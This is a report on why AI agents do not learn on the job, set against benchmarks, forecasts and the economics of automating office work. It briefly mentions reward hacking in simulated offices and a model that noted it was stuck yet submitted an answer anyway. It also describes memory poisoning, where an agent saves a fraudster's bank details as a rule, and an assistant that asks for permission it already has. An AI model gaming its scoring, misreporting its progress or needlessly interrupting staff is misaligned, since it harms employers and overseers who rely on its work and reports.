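An AI agent can apply a correction for the rest of a conversation, but the underlying model does not change, so the correction is lost unless somebody saves it. Companies can partly make up for this by writing rules down, letting the agent keep notes or training the model further. Agents became much better at asking for missing information in 2026, with the best score on one test rising from well under half in April to almost 80% in December. They did worse on tasks in which the facts change from day to day. Neither kind of test measures whether an agent improves over months in the same office. Forecasters disagree about how much that matters, and their dates for AI that learns a job as people do have ranged from 2028 to the mid-2030s.

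### What a new clerk picks up

On the first day, an accounts clerk may learn from the manual to hold any payment where the bill and the delivery record disagree. By the third month, the clerk also knows that one paper supplier sends large orders in two vans a day apart, so a delivery of 100 boxes out of 120 is a problem only if the rest don't arrive the next day. The clerk has learned that the warehouse staff answer the phone but not email, and that the finance director wants to hear about any held bill from a certain supplier, which once stopped deliveries over a late payment.

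Intercom uses the term "local knowledge" for rules that are not in the manual and that staff pass from person to person. Employees need time to learn these rules. In a study of AI advice at a software company, support agents who worked without the AI were apparently still improving after their second month. A rule that matters in one case out of 200 comes up only about once a week for a clerk who handles 40 cases a day.

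### Why the model does not remember

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Using the model does not change them. Everything specific to a case reaches the model through its context window, the text it can take in at one time. If an employee tells the agent that the supplier uses two vans, the agent can apply this five minutes later because the sentence is still in that text. Researchers call this in-context learning. The next case starts with the same weights but without that sentence.

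A rule that applies to one in 200 cases would come up 20 times a day for an agent that handles 4,000 cases daily. If nobody saved the rule, the agent could make the same mistake or ask the same question each time.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes the same pattern in writing essays with a model. Its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs but became good once it had Patel's rewrites to work from. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had learned about Patel's style.

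Developers could in principle adjust a model's weights after every correction, but many customers share the same model, and one company's rule about a supplier would be wrong for other customers or confidential from them. An adjustment that fixes one answer can also make others worse, so developers would have to keep retesting the model.

### Six ways to teach an AI agent

**Written procedures.** The simplest method is to put the office manual in the prompt, the text that a program gives the model before each case. Someone has to write the manual, and the model has to process it at every step. Suppose the manual is 13,000 tokens long, a case takes 30 steps and the developer charges $3 per million tokens (an invented price). The manual alone then adds $1.17 to each case, before the discount that developers usually give for repeated text. A manual covers only what its author thought of, and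 a longer one is not always better. In the simulated bank, models did much worse when the prompt contained every document than when it contained only the relevant ones.

**Recorded demonstrations.** A program can record the screen, the clicks and perhaps a spoken explanation while an employee processes an invoice. The agent then gets the recording, or a list of steps that another model has extracted from it. Recording takes the employee little extra time, but it often leaves out the reasons for each step. If the invoice matched its purchase order, the recording doesn't show the agent what to do when one doesn't match. The agent may also copy a detail that applied only to that invoice, such as an account code.

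An AI agent can keep notes in a file, such as "this supplier delivers in two vans, so wait a day", and a program can add the file to later cases or search it for relevant lines. This costs little and works like a clerk's notebook, but it fails when the agent leaves out something important. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid a hard-won improvement after summarizing a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. Old notes can also mislead the agent. According to Tang and colleagues, memory systems typically treat what they retrieve as a flat collection of text fragments, with no record of which version replaced which. An agent could find last year's refund limit beside this year's and not know which applies. A false note can do more damage than a single false answer, since an agent that saves a fraudster's "new bank details"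 as a rule could send every later payment to the wrong account.

A skill file contains the instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with a short program. The agent opens it only when that job comes up, which uses fewer tokens than putting the whole manual in every prompt. A file for invoices might include the approval limits and a program that compares the bill, the order and the delivery record the same way each time. A company can test the file once and give it to every agent. But an agent may open the wrong file or none, and an employee still has to update the file when the rules change.

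A developer can fine-tune the model on the employer's past cases and the staff's answers, which adjusts its weights to make similar answers more likely. This suits preferences that are hard to put into words, such as the tone of a letter. It requires many good examples and new tests after each round, and the company has to repeat the work when it moves to a newer model. Removing an outdated rule from the model's weights is also difficult, whereas anyone can delete a line from a notes file. Past records include the staff's mistakes and omit many of their reasons. For example, a log may show that a clerk held a payment but not the call to the warehouse that explained it.

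**Reinforcement learning in simulated offices** has an agent attempt tasks many times in a copy of office software. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Both the simulation and the scoring are expensive to build, and an agent may learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing the job properly. *CoworkEnv* (2026) also uses synthetic office environments, but to train compact models by imitation instead. In a simulated office, an agent can learn habits that help in most offices, such as checking for new email, but it will not learn about the two vans unless somebody has built them into the simulation.

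The four methods that do not change the model's weights can still make a large difference. In the errand tests, Wajo's assistant kept almost all of its lead over the basic models when Olieslagers and colleagues switched off its safety checks, so the lead came mainly from the rest of its set-up. However, Wajo's engineers designed that set-up, rather than the assistant working it out from experience as a clerk would.

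Memory can also hinder an assistant, as it did with Wajo's. When an errand required someone's contact details, the basic model searched the user's address book first. Wajo's assistant often checked its stored notes about the user, found nothing, and then asked the user for the details or left them out.

### Jobs that last several days

*ClawMark* (2026) tests agents on 100 tasks that each last two to six simulated working days. The agent has files, email, a calendar, a spreadsheet and a company knowledge base. Between days, the test changes some records. The agent learns of about half of these changes from a morning message and has to discover the rest.

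In one task, the agent handles an insurance claim for ¥1.2 million of fire damage. New evidence arrives over six days, including a sensor log and an access log entry from the warehouse. Somebody also overwrites the table of rates without telling the agent. The agent must not approve or reject the claim on the second day, because the fire department's final report has not arrived. A program checks the records after each day, running an average of 15 checks per task.

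In April 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best partial score, 75.8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 got the most tasks entirely right, with only 20%. On the 73 tasks that lasted three days, Sonnet's average fell from 83.1% on the first day to 72.6% on the second, when the first outside changes arrived, and rose only to 74.2% on the third. Six of the seven models did worse on the second day than on the first.

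The agents failed 56.5% of the checks for unannounced changes, compared with 31.6% of all checks. They also failed 53.6% of the checks on whether they had entered a result in the right system. An insurer would notice this second kind of failure quickly, because even a correctly decided claim goes unpaid if the decision isn't entered in the claims record.

The drop on the second day may have causes other than forgetting. The later checks may be harder, and each model went through the tasks only once. Relying on yesterday's rate table is also more a bad habit than a failure of memory. An instruction such as "check every file again each morning" or general training could correct it without any knowledge of a particular insurer. Today's models are also newer than those in the test.

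*ClawMark* resets the office between tasks, so an agent that has finished one fire claim starts the next without that experience. Measuring on-the-job learning would require comparing an agent that has worked through several hundred of an office's cases and kept its notes with a fresh copy of the same agent. Both would handle the same new cases, and the difference in their scores would show how much the experience helped.

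### Knowing when to ask

A clerk who doesn't know a rule can ask a colleague, which makes sense when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the interruption. If an invoice has a 10% chance of being $280 too high, paying it without asking costs $28 on average, while three minutes of a colleague's time costs about $1 at the median wage of an American customer service representative.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask questions at the right moments. They took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. In one task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor racing without being told what counts as "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies a missing fact only if asked specifically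 about it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

Many gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database task when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task. A form that collects all the questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The table gives the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

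| Model, spring 2026 | Database tasks, all information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

An agent fails a task if it misses even one gap, which explains much of the fall. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time would find all four gaps in a task about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would be about 36%, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

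The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely asked questions and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score its questions. The score, Ask-F1, combines precision (*P*, the share of questions that concern a real gap) with recall (*R*, the share of gaps the agent asks about):

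Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall and 8% precision, which gives a score of 14.5%.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each useful question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After practice on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and completed more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved its questions on database tasks. This suggests that a developer can teach an agent when to ask before deploying it in a particular office.

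Newer models are far better at asking questions. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking put Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra with 65.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon with 50.3%. Scale Labs does not label these scores, but they are probably the share of tasks completed, since the figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly match the original results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3%, up from 24% across both kinds of task in April, so a change in the test conditions may account for some of the improvement since April. Developers could also have trained on the two-thirds of tasks that are public. Even so, the 41-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Muse Wonder 1.0 in the same ranking is large.

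Wajo's assistant also asked more questions when it already had permission. Olieslagers and colleagues found that on errands where the simulated user had already agreed to the action, the user still had to answer the assistant 0.42 times per errand, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 for the basic models. At that rate, an agent handling 400 cases a day would interrupt staff about 170 times for permission it already had. The number in real office work should be lower, because the test errands closely resembled ones that called for a question.

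A good clerk asks what counts as "quick" once and remembers the answer. An agent in *HiL-Bench* starts each task afresh, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it would ask the same question again the next day. In an office, the agent would have to save the answer in a notes file and look it up when the question came up again.

### Does the missing ability delay office automation?

In June 2025 Patel argued that models' inability to learn on the job would delay them by years in matching human office workers. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with Patel's podcast, on short, language-only tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post, and rated them five out of ten. A new human editor might begin at the same level, but would then notice small things, learn what the audience likes and improve. Patel compared instructing a model to teaching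 the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong. Patel argued that no student would learn to play this way, even if the notes kept improving.

Patel gave a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts and invoices. Patel gave the same chance that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work. Patel saw no obvious way to add such learning to current models, but pointed out that the first GPT model had come out only seven years earlier. If AI progress had stopped in June 2025, Patel thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

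Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. Trinh and colleagues quote a 2025 post in which he complained that agents "don't ask humans, lack the right context, and try to one-shot everything". That October, the Dwarkesh Podcast published an interview with him titled "AGI is still a decade away", which implies human-level general AI in about 2035. Karpathy gave several reasons why an agent could not yet replace an employee or an intern, including that agents don't retain what they learn.

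Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel the opposite. Bricken said that even if progress stalled, companies could easily collect data on each white-collar task, and AI would automate those tasks within five years. On this view, a model that has practised thousands of kinds of office task does not need to learn much in any one office. They also expected an agent to be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026. That forecast looks too early, because the best agents complete only about 40% of long computer tasks without an error.

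Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, this question in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Amodei placed in-context learning somewhere between short-term and long-term human learning, and thought the lack of human-style learning probably didn't matter. Mowshowitz adds that training on more data clearly works, and asks what would happen to anything a model learned on the job when a new model arrives every two months.

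In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel answers the case for broad training by arguing that laboratories would have no reason to build so many skills into their models in advance if AI that learns like a human were close. This is a fair point about what laboratories expect, but it does not show that office work needs such a learner, since training in advance could be clumsy and still be good enough for processing invoices.

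Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's 2025 essay that the difference between models and people is one of degree. Models are worse at judging whether they have done something well and need more examples to improve, but they are getting better at both. Greenblatt thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. Greenblatt added that on most useful tasks, agents fail for reasons other than a lack of learning.

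For routine clerical work, the test results mostly support Greenblatt and Bricken. Much of what an accounts clerk learns consists of facts, such as "this supplier uses two vans", which can be written in a sentence, unlike how to play the saxophone. In Zapier's office tests, even small models did well once they had hints about where to look. Agents also became much better at asking questions within eight months, without any lasting memory, so one of Karpathy's three complaints is now much weaker.

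But written knowledge is not always enough. In the banking test, the models of March 2026 failed most cases even when given exactly the right documents. Someone also has to collect the hundreds of small facts that a clerk would pick up on the job, and keep them current. AI's inability to learn on the job may therefore raise the cost of setting it up in each office more than it delays the date when AI can do routine office work. Patel's argument is stronger for jobs like editing, where the employer recognises good work but cannot write down what makes it good.

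### What Patel changed in November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. An AI that matched every expert could presumably also learn to work in a new workplace, so the new forecast implies that AI will be able to do this at least two years before 2032.

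One reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research also has many problems with measurable answers, such as whether a change makes training more efficient. Another reason was evidence that AI already speeds up its own development. After three months inside Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

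Patel's view of current models hardly changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel says that they are less productive because they lack human-like learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, Patel now expects AI to gain these abilities sooner. If AI takes over AI research, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that could include human-like learning.

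*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made almost the same argument in reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He gave on-the-job learning a 50% chance by the end of 2028, because he expected automated research to bring forward innovations that might otherwise arrive in 2032. His group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its dates earlier. Its forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026).

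These new dates are based on the expected speed of AI research, not on any demonstration that an agent has learned one office's work over several months. If automated research is slower than Patel and Kokotajlo expect, employers will still have to write down what their clerks know.

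## What dates follow from the measured pace of improvement?

If AI keeps improving at the pace researchers measured from 2024 to 2025, it will complete about 90% of text-based job tasks acceptably by 2030. Different ways of extending the trend put 99% between 2034 and 2038, so the date depends heavily on how reliable the AI has to be. Newer models have improved faster than this on several other tests. But the tasks used to measure the trend came with all the information needed to do them, whereas much of a clerk's work is finding that information.

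### Six thousand tasks, rated by people who do them

The broadest measurement comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper by MIT's FutureTech group. The group collected 60,845 ratings of answers that 41 language models gave to 6,648 kinds of job task.

The study started from O*NET, the US government's list of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which made up 63% of the list. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long. Models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

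The raters were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation, and nobody told them that an AI had written the answers. Each rater confirmed that an example was realistic and scored five answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A score of 1 to 3 means someone would have to redo most or all of the work, 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing, and 7 or more means it needs no editing. A 7 is minimally sufficient, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than an average worker.

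Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. In office and administrative support, the group that includes clerks and customer service representatives, 63.9% of answers scored at least 7. That is higher than in law (49.8%) but lower than in installation and repair (69.0%), where the test covered only the written part of the job.

A score of 8 is the closest of these to task parity. But the raters scored only AI answers, and an average employee's work sometimes falls below their usual standard. If people's own work would score 8 or more only 70% of the time, AI would reach parity at 70% rather than 100%, which is closer to its 49.7%.

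### The fitted trend

Mertens and colleagues then estimated how success depends on the length of the task and the age of the model. Their equation uses log-odds. A 60% chance of success means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. For the leading models, the result is

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(*T*) + 0.411 × *R*

where *T* is the number of minutes a person needs and *R* is the model's release date in years after January 2023. For a task of an hour and a half, this gives about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

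Task length has little effect on success rates. Across all 41 models, making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate by about 7 percentage points. In office and administrative support, the drop is only about 3.5 points. Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

If the trend continues, leading models will produce minimally sufficient answers to 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for answers as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for better-than-average answers. Mertens and colleagues say that success at the average worker's level could be nearly perfect by 2035, but they consider all these projections optimistic about the speed of progress.

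### How the required reliability sets the date

A forecast for 2030 is of limited use to an employer who needs 99% of cases to be right. The table extends the trend for 90-minute tasks to show when it would reach each of four levels of reliability. These dates are calculated from the published figures, and Mertens and colleagues do not give them.

| Success rate needed | Fitted equation | Constant gain from 60% to 70% | Failures halve every 2.5 years |
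|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 95% | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| 99% | 2034 | 2036 | 2038 |
| 99.9% | 2040 | 2042 | 2046 |

The second column of dates uses only the two rounded success rates. The rise from 60% to 70% over five quarters increases the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.85, or by 0.35 a year. At that pace, the success rate would rise from 70% at the end of September 2025 to roughly 92% in 2030 and 99% in 2036. The fitted equation gives earlier dates because its yearly gain is larger, at 0.41.

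The last column also starts from 70%, but it assumes the failure rate keeps halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, as Mertens and colleagues estimate. With a constant gain in log-odds, the halving time instead gets shorter as success approaches 100%. At a gain of 0.41 a year, it falls from about 2.6 years when the model succeeds 65% of the time to about 1.7 years when it almost always succeeds. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because no model in the study was anywhere near 99% success.

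The three methods forecast dates within about a year of each other for AI reaching 90% reliability, about four years apart for 99%, and six years apart for 99.9%. Raising the required reliability from 90% to 99.9% changes the date more than the choice of method does, adding 12 to 17 years.

An AI assistant handling a clerk's 40 cases a day would fail four times a day at a 90% success rate, twice a week at 99%, and once every five weeks at 99.9%. Four failures a day could be acceptable if they are obvious and easy to fix, such as awkwardly worded letters, but even one every five weeks could be too many if each is a large payment to the wrong account.

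If trained clerks get 95% of cases right, AI would match them in the early 2030s, according to the table, about four to six years before it reaches 99%. The dates for office work should be slightly earlier than those in the table. AI succeeds on 63.9% of office tasks, compared with 60% of tasks overall, and the difference equals about five months of progress at the fitted pace, although office tasks also tend to be shorter.

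### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of task that an AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced this measure, the time horizon, in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take when they succeed.
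2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

A two-hour horizon therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the AI usually works several times faster. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

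The first four rows of the table come from the January 2026 revision by METR (2026), and the last comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR corrected a calculation error in March, so its current figures for the older models may differ slightly.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
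| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January revision gives almost the same doubling time for the whole period (196 days), but shorter ones for models since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days). METR had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks.

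The newest measurements are the least certain because the best models can now do most of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November, METR evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. But models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

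A program can check the results of some office tasks but not others. For example, it can check whether a payment matches its invoice, but not whether a clerk was right to let a good customer pay late.

### Why length matters more for software

Mertens and colleagues estimate that success falls much faster as tasks get longer in METR's data (a slope of −1.08) than in their own (−0.27). If an AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of a certain length, its success rate on tasks ten times as long would be about 34% for METR's software tasks and 53% for the MIT tasks.

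There are two simple possible explanations for the difference. METR includes some very easy tasks that take people only seconds, but leaving these out changes the slope only to −0.99. The raters may also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would make the curve look flatter, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

The more likely explanation is that the work itself differs. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope should be steep if longer tasks contain many more steps that depend on one another. A long software task is often a chain of such steps, while a memo has fewer, and one weak paragraph need not make the rest unusable.

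The format of the MIT tasks probably also flattens the curve. Whether a task takes a person 20 minutes or 20 hours, the model gets about 150 words of instructions and writes at most 700 words, so a long task gives it few extra chances to go wrong. The 700-word limit may matter little, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words, but the model also doesn't have to open files, update records or wait for a colleague.

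Data from ordinary work at an AI company support this explanation. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35% of those that would take four to eight. That is a drop of 11 percentage points, whereas doubling the length of an MIT task would lower the rate by about two. The steep drop therefore isn't only due to METR's tasks being artificial.

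Customer support and office work include both kinds of task. Answering a customer's question about refund rules is similar to the MIT tasks, while processing a disputed invoice across three programs is more like METR's. In *OSWorld 2.0*, success also fell sharply as tasks got longer.

### Gradual or sudden automation?

Mertens and colleagues describe two patterns of AI improvement. In a "rising tide", AI gets somewhat better at everything each year. In a "crashing wave", it goes from almost always failing at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a short time, so the workers who do that task have little warning.

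The two sets of data imply different speeds. At the fitted MIT pace, AI would take almost seven years to go from 20% to 80% success on a given task. With the slope of −1.08 and the doubling times METR found since 2023 and 2024, the same change would take two to three years on a software task. (This is a rough calculation that assumes both trends continue.)

The MIT data give a doubling time of 2.7 months, even shorter than METR's, mainly because success rates fall so little as tasks get longer. A small improvement is then enough to bring tasks twice as long up to the same success rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in the success rate.

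They argue that workers and governments will have several years to adapt because AI is improving gradually across many tasks. Its ability is improving gradually, but automation could still come suddenly. Employers might hand over a task once AI gets 95% of cases right. On the fitted curve, ten-minute and ten-hour tasks would reach that level only 16 months apart. An office's error rates might fall slowly for years before most of its written work became suitable for AI at about the same time. Employers have different standards for different tasks, which would spread the change out.

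### What the expert panel predicted

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a recurring survey of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers), superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, participants forecast when an AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median year by which participants gave this a 50% chance was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

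The panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

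On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that AI's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already seemed much too low.

The experts' date of 2030 also looks late. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would take until September 2026 with METR's fastest doubling time and until the end of January 2027 with its slowest.

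But the same experts expect AI to match professionals much later. The panel defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. This standard is far higher than matching a typical clerk, so these dates are not forecasts for routine office work. They do show that these experts don't take an eight-hour time horizon to mean that AI can do most people's jobs.

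### Tests and real work

METR gives reasons not to read a time horizon as a forecast of automation. The people it times are new to each project, like a contractor on the first day, so an employee who knows the office would be faster. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

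In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are too contrived to support conclusions about the economy, since they involve no other people and mistakes rarely have consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people drawn from its own circles. Both criticisms matter more for the horizon's length than for its growth rate, since an error that makes every task look twice as long wouldn't change the doubling time. But they do matter for the growth rate if AI improves more slowly at messy work.

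Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. At 80% success, agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Naam puts the benchmark-based estimate at almost nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. That estimate is already past the eight-hour mark that experts expected in 2030, but in the company data AI is reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes.

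The MIT figures are similar to those from the companies. In late 2025, leading models reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less. This limit may affect customer support less than research, because many support cases are short.

### Would newer models change the dates?

The newest models that the MIT raters scored came out in August 2025, so the MIT trend leaves out more than a year of releases. Progress has been much faster on other measures. OpenAI's agents went from 23% to 46% on its two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026. In log-odds, they gained about 1.8 a year, more than four times the MIT pace. The best voice and desktop agents gained about as much per year in the tests described earlier, and the best scores on the Remote Labor Index rose even faster.

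If the MIT success rate had risen at 1.8 a year since September 2025, it would now be about 95% and would reach 99% in late 2027. That pace seems unlikely because developers can train models on tasks that a program can score, but have more trouble when success is a matter of opinion. Human ratings also contain some noise. If raters reject one good answer in 20 because of taste or carelessness, no model can score above 95%.

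Epoch AI, a research group, also tested six current models directly on tasks from its own work. None, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Epoch's work is research and so harder than most clerical work, but the result makes it hard to believe that AI is already close to 99% on office tasks in general. The MIT group could settle the matter by testing the newer models on its examples.

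The choice of tasks, however, is a reason to expect later dates. GPT-4 left out 37% of the O*NET list, and the remaining examples had to contain everything the model needed. An example based on the invoice with the missing boxes would state what the warehouse had recorded and ask for an email to the supplier, whereas a clerk has to find the delivery record first. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out work that depends on files, software or repeated contact with other people. The table's dates are therefore best read as dates for drafting, answering and summarizing, and parity in a whole clerical job should come later.

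### If the pace changes

Every date here is based on the assumption that progress continues at a steady rate. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue as before or accelerate dramatically.

Mertens and colleagues expect a slowdown. Developers have already increased the computing power behind their leading models by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Improvements in chips and in training methods may slow as well.

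The best evidence for acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks has been about twice as fast since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80% of it due to the company's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

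With the constant gain from 60% to 70%, AI would reach 99% on 90-minute tasks in 2036. If the gain had doubled from October 2025, it would get there in early 2031, and if the gain had halved, in about 2047. The date for 90% would move much less, to 2027 if the gain had doubled or 2033 if it had halved.

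## Are employers replacing support and office staff as predicted?

About one in five customer service leaders say their organisations have cut staff because of AI, and that share barely changed between late 2025 and late 2026. More often, companies let support teams shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled. Worldwide, call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The evidence on office work is weaker. The United States has fewer white-collar jobs than expected from past growth, but high interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could explain part of the gap.

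### The cost of a case that AI tries first

Suppose AI tries every support case first and passes the ones it can't resolve to a human agent. The expected cost of a case is

cost = *a* + (1 − *r*)*h* + *eL*

where *a* is the AI's cost per case, *r* is the share of cases it resolves, *h* is the cost of a case handled by a person, *e* is the share of cases in which the AI makes a costly mistake, and *L* is the average loss from such a mistake.

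In an example with invented figures, an AI costs $1 per case, resolves 60% of cases and makes a $50 mistake in 1% of all cases, while human agents handle the cases it can't resolve. If those agents cost $6 per case, the company pays an average of $1 + $2.40 + $0.50 = $3.90 per case, 35% less than without the AI. If it uses offshore agents who cost $2 per case, it pays $1 + $0.80 + $0.50 = $2.30, which is 15% more than without the AI.

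The AI saves money only when *rh* is greater than *a* + *eL*, which is $1.50 here. It therefore has to resolve more than 25% of cases if a human agent costs $6 per case, and more than 75% if the agent costs $2. The table shows two more scenarios.

| Situation | AI | People | Mistakes | Total | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
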